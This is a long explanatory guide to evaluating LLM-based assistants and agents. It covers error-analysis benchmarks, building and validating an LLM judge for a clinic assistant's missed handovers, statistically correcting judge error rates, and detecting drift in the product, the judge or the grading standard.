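Researchers test whether models can find errors by using traces in which people have already labelled them. One collection, TRAIL, has 148 traces with 841 labelled errors in more than 20 categories. The strictest measure in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) is the share of a system's reported errors that match a human label in both place and category. Another collection, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. *FALAT* (2026) describes the task as naming the agent responsible and the step that decided the failure, though a looser score accepts a step up to five away from the correct one.

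These scores are less informative about a model's usefulness than they seem. Models are graded against human labels, so a model can't do better than the people who wrote them, and it loses marks for finding a real error they missed. TRAIL's strictest measure also doesn't penalize omissions. The average trace has between five and six labelled errors, and a system that correctly reported only one of them would score 100%.

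*Agentic CLEAR* (2026) compares automatically found issues with TRAIL's labels in 117 traces and shows how misleading an overall score can be. A baseline that relied only on how common each category is scored 0.459 out of 1 on a measure that pools all the errors, but 0.199 on one that weights each category equally. A tool could therefore get a respectable overall score by guessing the common errors while missing the rare ones that the clinic most needs help with.

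*ParaRecover* (September 2026) tested mainstream models on faulty runs by agents that use several tools in parallel. The models' average scores were below 70, and they did worse on errors that spanned several turns than on errors within a single turn. They were relatively good at locating errors but lost most of their marks for poor new plans. This is mildly encouraging for error analysis, where the model only has to find the fault and a person can plan the repair.

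Older results are mainly of historical interest. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and Claude models of the time found far fewer errors in single responses than people did. The evidence was mixed even then, because *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) cites other 2024 work in which models caught defects that human overseers had missed. That paper's own system, BenchGuard, uses current models to cross-check the parts of a benchmark against one another, and it found flaws in two prominent agent benchmarks that people had already reviewed. Models are well suited to finding contradictions between documents, because the task takes patience and little knowledge of what users want.

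Models also have an advantage with failures that only show up across many traces. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Chatrath and Xue, 2026) describes a system built at the AI company Scale that keeps thousands of traces in a database-like store. Some of its agents read small samples and propose explanations for what is going wrong. Others test each explanation on the whole collection and report how common the pattern is, with examples. In one collection, a spreadsheet agent tried to fix a problem by turning on the same Excel setting in 17 runs, and all 17 failed. Someone reading just one of those runs would probably have thought the attempt reasonable.

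Engineers who worked from the system's reports raised the spreadsheet agent's score by 30.4 percentage points, from 27.0% to 57.4%, while those who worked from Claude Code's reports raised it by 16.2 points. Scale built the system it was testing. Manglik and colleagues don't describe a group of engineers who read the traces themselves, so the result doesn't show that the system beats a human reader. The benchmark also had an answer key, so somebody had already decided what counted as a failure, and the system only had to explain it.

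Another part of the study supports the value of error analysis, whoever does it. Manglik and colleagues let a coding agent repair the spreadsheet agent without human help. When the coding agent had a report from any of three systems, the spreadsheet agent reached a pass rate of 81% to 84%. Without a report, the coding agent was making the spreadsheet agent worse by the third round, because it set its own priorities, which were often wrong.

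### A test of evaluators proposed by an agent

In September 2026 Anthropic released a Claude Code plugin that proposes evaluators and helps build them. Husain (2026), in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, describes a livestream in which he and a colleague, Isaac Flath, tried it on conversations from an apartment leasing assistant.

Claude first listed several possible failures, asked which one to turn into an evaluator, and recommended the rules for transferring calls. Husain and Flath hadn't read the conversations, so they couldn't tell whether transfers were a real problem or worth the effort. They accepted the recommendation because they thought a typical user would. Claude then asked them to skim long conversations in a text file and report wrong labels in a separate chat. Later it showed them totals and asked whether they would have scored any case differently, which they couldn't answer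 without seeing the cases.

The finished evaluator checked for four faults together: mishandling the request for confirmation, speaking between the caller's consent and the transfer, speaking during or after the transfer, and mentioning the software's inner workings aloud. A conversation passed only if it had none of them. Husain would have split the evaluator up, particularly because three of the four checks needed only ordinary code.

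Yet Husain was impressed by the failures the plugin found, which included problems with handovers to staff and with formatting, and some that other automated approaches had missed. He called the plugin's performance the strongest yet from a tool that looks for problems in a single pass. Parlance Labs had earlier compared automated evaluations with people's labels on 100 traces, according to *AI Evals*.

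Husain mostly objects to the order of work. The recommended evaluator may have been a good choice, since missed handovers were among the three main problems at Nurture Boss, another assistant for apartments, but Husain and Flath had no way to know. The test covered a single session with one product, and Husain doesn't report how many of the proposed failures were real or how many the plugin missed. He teaches a course on the subject and publishes a competing tool, and the plugin's author has promised changes. The test is good evidence that this version prompted users for decisions too early, but it provides little evidence of how well agents find failures in general.

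### Deciding what counts as a failure

*Catching One in Five* shows that a conversation can pass an automatic check even when a model detects a fault in it, if nobody has told the model that the fault matters. Zhang, Wang and Lei used generated conversations to test an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic pass/fail check failed none, but human review confirmed 23 defects.

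The LLM judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described a fault in confirming the order or in the contents of the cart. The rubric had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalization), and the judge scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. These included cases like that of a test customer who asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The automatic check never used the judge's scores, so none of this affected the result. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule.

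Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that automated judging can't replace human review, but most of their evidence comes from a badly connected system. With a better rubric and a working connection, the same judge might have caught many of the defects. The researchers sorted the judge's notes by keyword, which shows what the notes were about but not how many were right. People had not specified in the rubric that a wrongly confirmed order is a failure.

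Suggestions also need checking, whether a person or a model makes them. In a later batch from the same project, reviewers raised 147 suspected issues, and a second reviewer tried to refute each one and confirmed 85. Zhang, Wang and Lei call this process "human-in-the-loop" but describe the second reviewer as "prompted", so models may have done some of what they treat as human judgment.

### The case for handing over all of it

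A model can read all 4,000 of the clinic's conversations and give the last one as much attention as the first, which a tired person can't. Anthropic's automated reviewer found the Claude Code caching bug that several human reviewers had missed. Some of the earlier advice against delegation is also out of date. In 2025 Husain and Shankar wrote that only human review would catch faults that arise in particular circumstances, such as when users paste data from Excel, but Scale designed its system to find that kind of pattern. For technical faults like a wrong date or a failed tool call, a team with a capable model and complete records has little reason to prefer a human reviewer.

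*We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too*, a letter from April 2025, argues that many teams add automated evaluations too late and rely on people to judge outputs for too long. An advocate of full automation could add that most of the clinic's standards exist outside the manager's head, in written policies, old complaints and records of how receptionists handle calls, which a model could also read.

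One objection is that a model lacks knowledge nobody has written down. The receptionists may know that one dentist always runs late on Mondays, so a slot straight after lunch is no use to a patient with a train to catch. The trace doesn't show this, so a model would approve the booking. This objection will get weaker, because someone can write the fact down or give the model the clinic's record of actual start times, from which it can work out that the dentist runs late. Fuller records help in other settings too. *When to Intervene?* (2026) assembles 1,259 agent traces with 1,403 labelled error events, and most of the traces include screenshots showing the screen before and after the agent tried to correct itself.

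A harder problem is that some standards don't exist yet. The manager hadn't considered fillings when writing the first rule about pain, so there was no correct rule about them for a model to discover. A better model might often predict correctly what the manager would decide. But the people who graded the hospital intake chatbot disagreed about whether it should express sympathy, and making a model more accurate would not settle whose view should prevail.

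This reply justifies less human reading than it may appear to. Criteria drift shows that people need to see some outputs before they can settle their standards. It doesn't show that they need to see 30 or find them unaided. An agent could read the whole archive, pick the ten conversations in which the clinic's rules conflict or give no answer, and ask the manager to decide each one. That would take perhaps half an hour. The manager could also accept the model's judgment on everything, as small businesses accept the default settings of most software. The clinic would then have a standard, but nobody there would have compared it with what patients need.

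### Whether suggestions bias the reader

The main argument for reading the first 30 traces without AI is that early suggestions can steer the reader. Husain and Shankar warn that an agent's guesses may lead people to miss failures that take product knowledge to recognize. They offer this as advice and don't cite an experiment, but two studies of criteria make it plausible. The dietitians in Szymanski and colleagues' study wrote different kinds of criteria after reading a model's outputs, and the experts who used Attune rarely went back to its list once they had checked it. Neither study compared people who saw suggestions with people who didn't.

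The clinic could run a small version of that comparison by hiding the agent's suggestions for a random half of the next 100 conversations. It would then count how many failures outside the agent's categories the manager notes in each half. If the manager notes far fewer when the suggestions are visible, the suggestions are probably narrowing what the manager looks for. A small difference would prove little with only 50 conversations in each half.

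The person's notes can also bias the agent. If it starts from 30 of them, it will mostly look for similar failures. One remedy is to have a second agent read the same conversations without seeing the notes, then compare the results. Suppose the manager finds 30 failed conversations in a new batch, the second agent finds 32 that the manager agrees are failures, and 24 are on both lists. If the two readers miss failures independently, the batch contains about 40 (30 × 32 ÷ 24). Together they have found 38, so about two are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because failures that are hard for the manager to see are often hard for the agent too, and neither will find one that breaks a standard the clinic hasn't thought of.

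## How to turn a failure into an automatic check and test the check

The clinic's team now knows how its assistant fails, but it can't reread thousands of conversations after every change. For each failure mode, the team can fix the cause without adding a check, write a code check, or build an LLM judge. Fixes and code checks are often quick, while a judge can take days of an expert's time.

### Repair, code check or judge

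A length limit in the assistant's instructions may be enough to fix overlong replies, so the team adds one and reads the next 30 replies. In his 2024 guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Husain tells teams to review the outputs again after such fixes, before they build a judge. Otherwise they may set up the judge to detect a fault that is about to disappear.

A code check, such as the clinic's calendar check, suits a failure that a definite rule can identify. As *AI Evals* points out, nobody has to label outputs for it, but the code can still be wrong. Husain and Shankar recommend testing each condition in the rule with examples that should pass and examples that should fail. They also recommend testing important edge cases, such as a booking stored as "2 pm" instead of "14:00".

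A judge makes sense when grading takes interpretation and the team expects to work on the failure repeatedly. According to *AI Evals*, a judge requires more than 100 labelled examples, weekly maintenance, and coordination between developers, product managers and experts.

The same failure can need a code check before release and a judge afterwards. When the team sends the test message "Can I come a week on Thursday?", it knows the right date, so code can compare that date with the booking. In a live conversation, nobody has recorded which date the patient meant, so a judge has to interpret the messages.

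| Failure mode | Repair to try first | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Reply too long for a text message | Add a length limit to the instructions | Code that counts characters |
| Wrong appointment time | Add today's date to the instructions | Code for test messages, a judge for live ones |
| Unsupported statement about insurance | Give the assistant the list of accepted insurers | A judge, if the errors continue |
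| Missed handover to staff | Rewrite the handover instruction | Code for test conversations, a judge for live ones |

The assistant still misses handovers after two rewrites of the instruction. Code can check a trace for whether the assistant alerted the front desk, but not for whether it should have, so the team decides to build a judge.

### Building the handover judge

The judge answers only one question, which is whether the patient needed a member of staff and the assistant failed to alert one. According to *AI Evals*, the most common mistake is asking a judge to catch too many kinds of error at once. If a judge of "overall quality" disagrees with the manager, it's hard to tell which part of its instructions to change. The judge gets only the messages and any alerts to staff, because irrelevant material such as calendar lookups can make its verdicts worse.

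The practice manager then grades conversations as pass or fail and gives a reason for each verdict. The judge's instructions include a few of these graded examples, which can convey parts of the standard that a one-line rule leaves out. The reasons therefore have to be as specific as the notes from the error analysis.

The team splits the conversations the manager labeled into training, development and test sets. Conversations in the training set may appear in the judge's instructions. The team runs the judge on the development set, looks at where its labels differ from the manager's, revises the instructions and tries again. After several rounds the instructions may fit those conversations too closely, so the team keeps the test set aside and uses it once, when it has finished making changes.

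Husain and Shankar suggest 100 to 200 labels per failure mode, with 10% to 20% for training and the rest split equally between development and testing. If possible, the development and test sets should each have 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures. The clinic's manager labels more than that, 440 conversations, because the team also wants to estimate how often handovers fail. The training set has 40 conversations, and the development and test sets have 200 each, including 40 failures per set. A random sample would contain too few missed handovers, so an agent searches for likely ones and the manager confirms them.

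Husain used a similar process with Honeycomb, a software company whose product turned plain-English requests into database queries. He sent Honeycomb's expert, Phillip Carter, a spreadsheet of queries with the judge's verdicts and reasons, and Carter added his own verdicts. Husain then revised the judge's instructions to bring its verdicts closer to Carter's, and after three rounds the two agreed more than 90% of the time. Carter said that reading the judge's reasons had exposed inconsistencies in his own grading, so some of the agreement may have come from him moving towards the judge. To avoid this, the clinic's manager labels the test set without seeing the judge's verdicts.

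Sometimes the judge disagrees with a label because it is missing part of the trace or because the label is wrong. In their study of a coffee-ordering agent, Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently label 80 conversations. One found 15 defects and the other found nine, including eight that both found. Of the eight that only one annotator found, seven were real defects that the other had missed. The clinic should therefore reread apparent false alarms before changing the judge's instructions. Software that rewrites the instructions automatically would also try to make the judge match the wrong labels, so *AI Evals* advises inspecting a few disagreements by hand first.

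On the test set, the judge flags 32 of the 40 missed handovers, a catch rate of 80%. It also flags 16 of the 160 good conversations, a false alarm rate of 10%. skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator*, a copy of Husain's instructions for coding agents, tells teams to keep revising the judge until it correctly classifies more than 90% of failures and of good outputs on the development set. The clinic's judge falls short, especially on failures, but whether that matters depends on how the clinic uses it.

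The clinic shouldn't combine the two rates into a single agreement score. The judge agrees with the manager on 176 of the 200 test conversations, or 88%. If 10% of live conversations contain a missed handover, the judge will agree with the manager on about 89% of all live conversations. A judge that always answered "pass" would agree on 90% and catch no missed handovers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that a judge can look accurate in this way when most outputs are good. Honeycomb's agreement score was more informative because about half of its examples were failures.

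### Letting software choose the checks

The manager chose the failure mode and labelled every example. In 2024, Shankar and colleagues tested how much a person's choice of criteria improves a set of checks by comparing EvalGen, the tool from their study of criteria drift, with SPADE, an earlier, fully automatic system.

In EvalGen, the user edits the suggested criteria and chooses code or an LLM judge for each. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks per criterion, and EvalGen runs them on all the outputs and discards any that crash. It uses the candidates' results to estimate which ungraded outputs are likely to be bad, to help pick the next one for the user to grade. With each grade, it updates its estimates of every candidate's catch rate and false alarm rate. At the end, it keeps the best candidate for each criterion if that candidate's false alarm rate is below a limit the user sets.

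SPADE writes its own criteria and looks for the smallest set of checks that covers them within the same limit. The researchers tried both systems on writing 100 product descriptions and extracting facts from 84 transcripts of doctor-patient calls. They had graded every output themselves and judged 49 of the descriptions and 27 of the medical outputs bad.

| Task and system | Number of checks | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
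|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions, SPADE | 9 | 49% | 39% |
| Product descriptions, EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% |
| Medical transcripts, SPADE | 5 | 33% | 10% |
| Medical transcripts, EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% |

On product descriptions, EvalGen caught about 36 of the 49 bad outputs with four checks, while SPADE caught 24 with nine. One of SPADE's checks searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", although a description can be negative without using them. EvalGen instead had an LLM judge decide whether the description was entirely positive. On the medical task, choosing the criteria by hand only removed unnecessary checks, such as one for a neutral tone, but both systems still missed two thirds of the bad outputs.

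EvalGen had an advantage in the experiment because the researchers who chose its criteria had also defined which outputs were bad. SPADE had the advantage of receiving all the graded outputs, while EvalGen received 16 per task. Neither system produced a good set of checks for the product descriptions, because both sets flagged about two in five good descriptions. The researchers had wanted to limit these false alarms to 10% of good outputs, but they raised the limit to 40% when SPADE couldn't find a set of checks that met it. They also gave EvalGen the 40% limit, so the result doesn't show whether it could have met a stricter one. Newer models would probably write better checks than GPT-4 did.

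### Checking that the judge applies the rule

A judge can agree with an expert without following its instructions closely. For example, patients who need staff often write more, so a judge could agree with the expert by flagging long conversations. One way to check for this is to reverse the rule in the judge's instructions and see whether its verdict changes.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tried this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark in which clinicians wrote the grading criteria for medical answers. Another model rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. The judge correctly changed its verdict in only 16.8% of pairs when the answers came from the model Gemma, and in 32.2% when they came from LLaMA.

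Almost all the other answers failed both the criterion and its opposite, which happened in 82.4% of pairs for Gemma and 64.7% for LLaMA. Some of those double failures may be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions doses fails both a criterion that requires it to recommend a dose and the opposite criterion, which requires it to advise against one.

In a second experiment, which is harder to explain away, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had a model write two answers, one that met it and one that broke it. The judge got both answers right in 37.7% of 493 pairs, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. It got both wrong in 17.8% and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest.

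All of these verdicts came from one judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is old by current standards. Gemma and LLaMA only wrote answers. The paper says its findings don't reflect a limit of model capacity, but it includes no test of a stronger judge. It therefore provides little evidence for that claim or about the models a team would use as judges today.

The clinic can easily run these tests on its own judge. The team takes 20 conversations in which the assistant correctly alerted staff and deletes every sign of the alert. The judge should fail all 20. Deleted alerts are probably easier to notice than real missed handovers, so even if the judge failed all 20, the team should still use 80% as its catch rate for real ones. But if the judge passed half of them, the team would know that it wasn't checking for the alerts.

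### From flags to a failure rate

The clinic runs the judge on 1,000 live conversations, about five weeks' worth, and the judge flags 170. Reporting 17% on the dashboard as the rate of missed handovers would count the false alarms and leave out the failures that the judge didn't catch.

The flags come from two groups. If a fraction *f* of conversations contain a missed handover, the judge flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Therefore 0.17 = 0.80*f* + 0.10(1 − *f*), which gives

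*f* = (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10.

In general, the corrected failure rate is the flag rate minus the false alarm rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and flag some healthy people. The correction gives the following split for the clinic's 1,000 conversations.

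| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed handover | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No missed handover | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| **Total** | **170** | **830** | **1,000** |

More than half of the flags are false alarms, although the false alarm rate is only 10%, because good conversations are nine times as common as bad ones. The judge is still useful for finding failures. The manager can read the 170 flagged conversations, at 36 seconds each, in less than two hours and find 80 missed handovers. Reading all 1,000 would take ten hours.

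The corrected failure rate of 10% is much less certain than it looks. With 40 failures in the test set, the true catch rate could plausibly be 65% to 90%, which would put the failure rate between about 13% and 9%. Uncertainty about the false alarm rate matters more, because 16 in 160 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 6% to 16%, which would put the failure rate between about 15% and 2%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies Rogan and Gladen's correction to LLM judges and gives a formula that combines these uncertainties. For the clinic, the formula produces a 95% interval of about 2% to 17%. Running the judge on more conversations would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly four fifths of the variance comes from the test labels.

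If the manager had instead graded 200 random live conversations and found 20 missed handovers, the interval would have been about 7% to 15%, so for a single estimate the clinic would have done better without the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge is more precise than using the same number of labels for human grading alone. By their formula, at a failure rate of 10%, a judge that recognizes failures and good outputs equally well has to get about 93% of each right to beat human grading, even if it can grade unlimited conversations. None of the seven judges they tested on one set of human preferences was that good, though one was accurate enough to beat human grading on an easier set.

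The judge becomes more worthwhile with repeated use because the clinic can reuse the same 200 test labels for next month's conversations, whereas an estimate from human grading alone needs new labels each time.

### When the correction misleads

Husain and Shankar ask for half of the labels to be failures, and missed handovers make up 20% of the clinic's test set but only about 10% of its live conversations. Having a larger share of failures in the test set doesn't bias the correction, because it uses the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately. Lee and colleagues confirm this in simulations. The mix does affect how precise the corrected estimate is, and their formula suggests that about 45 failures and 155 good conversations would be best for the clinic, which is close to its current mix.

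However, the failures in the test set have to resemble live failures. An agent found many of the clinic's test failures, and another model may also recognize them easily. The judge could then catch far fewer than 80% of live failures, which would make the corrected figure too low.

Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem. People grade a random sample of live conversations, then adjust the judge's overall rate by the average difference between their grades and the judge's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that a refined version was more precise than Rogan and Gladen's correction in simulations from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). But the method needs a sample with the same mix of failures as live traffic, so the clinic couldn't reuse its test set.

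Rogan and Gladen's correction works best when the catch rate is far above the false alarm rate. The formula divides by the gap between them, so a smaller gap magnifies any error in the labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In a labelled set of 164 pairs, the model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its catch rate was therefore 84 percentage points above its false alarm rate, compared with 70 for the clinic.

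The correction can even give impossible answers. If the clinic's judge flagged only 8% of next month's conversations, the corrected failure rate would be −3%. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a version of the correction put 30 of 35 accuracy figures above 100%, and the researchers treated this as a sign that it had broken down. When a judge flags nothing, the formula gives a failure rate of zero or less, whatever the catch rate. It would do so for Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent, whose automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations, although human review had confirmed 23 defects.

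Reusing old error rates for a new version of the product is riskier, because the result can be wrong and still look plausible. Suppose the clinic switches to a new model that promises to pass messages on but often doesn't. Missed handovers rise from 10% to 12% of conversations, but the judge now catches only half of them, and its false alarm rate falls to 6%. The judge therefore flags 11.3% of conversations. Using the old error rates, the clinic would calculate a failure rate of about 2% and conclude that the new model had almost solved the problem.

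Fiedler found a reversal like this with real models. Two judges graded biology answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and both were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when Qwen had written them. For one judge, the gap between the two rates was 38 points for Qwen's answers and 9 for Gemma's. When judge error rates measured on one model's answers were applied to both models, the comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the rates separately for each model before using one set for both.

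Correcting the measured difference between two versions takes a lot of labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled examples for each of the two versions it compared, and the corrected difference could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points.

### Monitoring a product and blocking a release

The clinic's judge is good enough for monitoring. If it flags 24% of the next 1,000 conversations instead of 17%, missed handovers have probably risen by about 10 percentage points (7 ÷ 0.70), as long as the judge's error rates haven't changed. The clinic doesn't need the exact failure rate to decide that someone should read the new flags, because checking a false alarm takes the manager an hour or two.

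The same judge would be a poor basis for deciding which versions to release. Suppose the team runs each new version on 100 stored conversations and blocks it if the judge flags any. Even a version that never missed a handover would get about ten false alarms, and its chance of passing would be roughly 1 in 38,000. A rule that allowed more flags would let through versions that had got worse. If a change raised missed handovers from 10% to 15% of conversations, the expected number of flags would rise only from 17 to about 20, and a difference that small could easily happen by chance.

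The clinic can check for missed handovers before release without using a judge, because the manager has already decided which stored conversations needed a member of staff. The team replays each of those conversations up to the patient's request, which *AI Evals* calls N-1 testing. Code then checks whether the new version alerts the front desk. The team can run the same test on the emergencies it found in the archive, and block any release that fails to alert staff to even one of them.

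Code has nothing definite to check for qualities such as tone, so a team may still want a judge before release. The judge can flag conversations for a person to read, and that person decides whether to block the release. To block releases on its own, a judge would need to be much more accurate. If it flagged 1% of good conversations and 90% of bad ones, the team could allow up to three flags in 100 conversations. This rule would pass about 98% of faultless versions and block about 99% of versions that failed in one conversation in ten. To show that the judge flags fewer than 1% of good conversations, the team would need to test it on about 300 of them and get no flags.

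Even then, passing the check would only show that known problems hadn't become common again. Zhang and colleagues call automated judging a "regression floor", useful for catching known defects that return but not for deciding whether the agent is good.

The clinic might get more from the handover judge by running it during live conversations. *AI Evals* advises against using LLM judges as guardrails in most products, because they are slow and can block good replies, but it allows for exceptions. This judge can alert the front desk a minute after the assistant replies, so it doesn't have to block anything. In a week of 200 conversations, it would send about 34 alerts, 16 of them for patients the assistant should have handed over and 18 of them unnecessary.

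## How to notice when the product, the judge or the standard has changed

In March, the clinic's dashboard showed missed handovers in 10% of conversations, after correcting for the judge's known errors. In September, it showed 11%. The practice manager then graded 100 random conversations from September and failed 20 of them. The assistant may have become much worse without the judge detecting it, or the manager may have graded more strictly than in March.

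After launch, a score can move because the assistant's replies, the patients' requests, the judge or the human standard changed. A score can also stay the same when something has changed. If the assistant improves while the judge gets stricter, the two effects may cancel out. If the manager's standard changes, the score may not move because the judge is still applying the old one.

### A test for each change

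In March the clinic set aside 100 random conversations, along with the manager's grades and the judge's verdicts on them. This is an anchor set, a fixed set of outputs that people and evaluators regrade at intervals. The replies can't change, so any change in the grades comes from the grader.

| What may have changed | What the clinic does | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Reruns the judge on the anchor set | The judge's verdicts now and in March |
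| The standard | Has the manager regrade the anchor set without seeing the old grades | The manager's grades now and in March |
| The assistant or the requests | Has the manager grade fresh conversations in the same sitting | Fresh conversations and regraded anchors |
| The assistant alone | Replays March's requests through today's assistant | Old and new replies to the same requests |

The manager should grade the anchors and the fresh conversations in one shuffled pile with the dates removed, since anyone who expects the assistant to have improved may grade the newer ones more leniently. The team should compare the judge's March and September verdicts on each conversation, because 17 flags in both months could be on different conversations.

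A change in patients' requests can look like a change in the assistant. Suppose the assistant misses handovers in 30% of conversations about bills and 5% of other conversations. If conversations about bills rise from 20% to 30% of the total, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 12.5%, although the assistant is no worse at either kind. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) notes that statistical methods for monitoring deployed models also distinguish between these two changes. The clinic can distinguish between them by replaying old requests or by tracking the failure rate for each kind of request separately.

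### What the clinic finds

The judge flags the same 17 of the 100 anchor conversations as in March, so there is no sign that it has changed. The manager failed 10 of the 100 in March and now fails 18.

| | March conversations | September conversations |
|---|---|---|
| March standard | 10% | 11% (the judge's corrected estimate) |
| September standard | 18% | 20% |

The failure rate is nearly the same in both months under either standard, but in each month it is eight or nine points higher under the September standard. Most of the apparent rise from 10% to 20% therefore comes from the change in standard, which the judge was never updated to reflect.

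Careless grading is an unlikely explanation. Ten anchor grades changed, nine from pass to fail and one from fail to pass. Inconsistency alone would produce a split at least this lopsided only about 2% of the time (2 × 11 ÷ 2^10). This calculation assumes the clinic picked the anchors at random. If it had picked 50 passes and 50 failures by their March grades, the failures would have included an unusually large share of the manager's mistakes, and correcting those would have made the manager look more lenient.

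The difference between 18 and 20 failures shows no clear change in the product. But with 100 conversations in each group, the true failure rate could have fallen by as much as 9 points or risen by as much as 13. The judge's estimates come from 1,000 conversations in each period, which narrows the range to between a fall of 4 points and a rise of 6. This narrower range applies to failures under the March standard, and it holds only if the judge's error rates have not changed.

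To see how the standard changed, the manager rereads the nine conversations that moved to fail. In seven of them, the assistant alerted the front desk only after the patient had asked for a person twice. The manager accepted late alerts in March, but has since read several conversations in which patients gave up before asking a second time. The judge passes the seven conversations because each contains an alert. Measured against the new grades, it catches only 8 of the 18 failures (44%, down from 80%) and flags 9 of the 82 good conversations (11%). With those rates, the correction formula converts September's flag rate of 17.7% into a failure rate of 20%, which matches the manager's figure. But 18 failures are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely, so the clinic shouldn't put the new figure on its dashboard yet.

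### Standards can rise while products stand still

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found a similar shift in a much larger group of graders. On the website Chatbot Arena, people write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, declare a tie or say that both are bad. The study covers 1.26 million votes between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change.

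For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters became harsher over time. Newcomers also started out harsher than earlier newcomers had, so grading on the site can't be the whole cause. Chen and colleagues think people had got used to better AI, but they have no record of which other systems the voters had used.

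The site as a whole shows how a steady score can mislead. The models improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last.

This evidence is weaker than the clinic's regrading in one respect, because voters wrote new prompts each time and nobody graded the same answer twice. Harder questions could therefore explain part of the rise. Controlling for features such as the prompt's language, difficulty and length reduced the rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month, but the researchers couldn't read the prompts.

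Unchanged models still worked well as a reference. Of 18 models with enough votes, 17 would have appeared to get worse. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly changes in pairs that didn't include the model being measured, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

Comparisons between answers also stayed more consistent than judgments of whether an answer was acceptable. Throughout 2024, the stronger model in each pair won about the same share of the votes that picked a winner. The clinic could therefore show the manager March's and September's replies to the same request, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which is better. The manager's choices would show whether the assistant had improved, but not whether either reply was good enough.

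### When the judge changes

Most teams use a judge model from a company that regularly replaces its models. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian exam-practice essays from 0 to 1,000 and compared five older models with their successors. Three successors scored lower and two scored higher, by 19 to 133 points on average. A school that moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen average scores fall by 133 points without any change in its students' writing.

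Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have revealed four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. The clinic needs more than 20 anchors because a pass or fail carries less information than a score out of 1,000. If a new judge wrongly flagged one extra conversation in every 20, it would change about one verdict in a set of 20 anchors, which could easily be chance, but about five in a set of 100.

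Sunkavalli advises teams to pin the judge, which means requesting a specific version of the model instead of whichever is current. Pinning prevents some silent changes, but the provider can still withdraw the version. One of the 12 models became unavailable partway through the study.

A newer judge isn't necessarily stricter or better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no robust gain in accuracy from one MiniMax release to the next. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested three judge upgrades on research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient, and the new Gemma model may have been slightly stricter. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each.

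Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If the new judge is simply harsher or more lenient, the team can recalibrate its scores. If it ranks outputs in a different order, no adjustment to the old scores will reproduce the new ones, so the team has to regrade the old outputs or keep the old judge. The team should not use a judge that gives nearly everything the same score. For the clinic's pass-or-fail judge, the corresponding signs would be more or fewer flags, flags on different conversations, and hardly any flags.

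They propose checking for these problems before the switch, using about 200 judge calls on an anchor set. They set the thresholds after seeing some of the results, then applied them unchanged to two later upgrades. In the one upgrade they followed up on a larger pool, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the anchor scores shifted in the right direction but by too little (0.45 standard deviations, against 0.73 on the pool). For Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift (0.30 against 0.11). Half of these anchors were deliberately clean or flawed examples, which may behave differently from ordinary ones. The clinic's random anchors avoid that problem, but running the old and new judges side by side on a week of live conversations would still be sensible.

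### The "Who Drifted" method

When a live score falls, the team has to decide whether to repair the product or the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) automates this decision for products that a judge monitors continuously. Before monitoring starts, people grade a fixed set of outputs, called anchors. The judge then grades a sample of live outputs and, after every fifth one, regrades an anchor picked at random. A worse product can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores on them move away from the human grades, the judge has changed.

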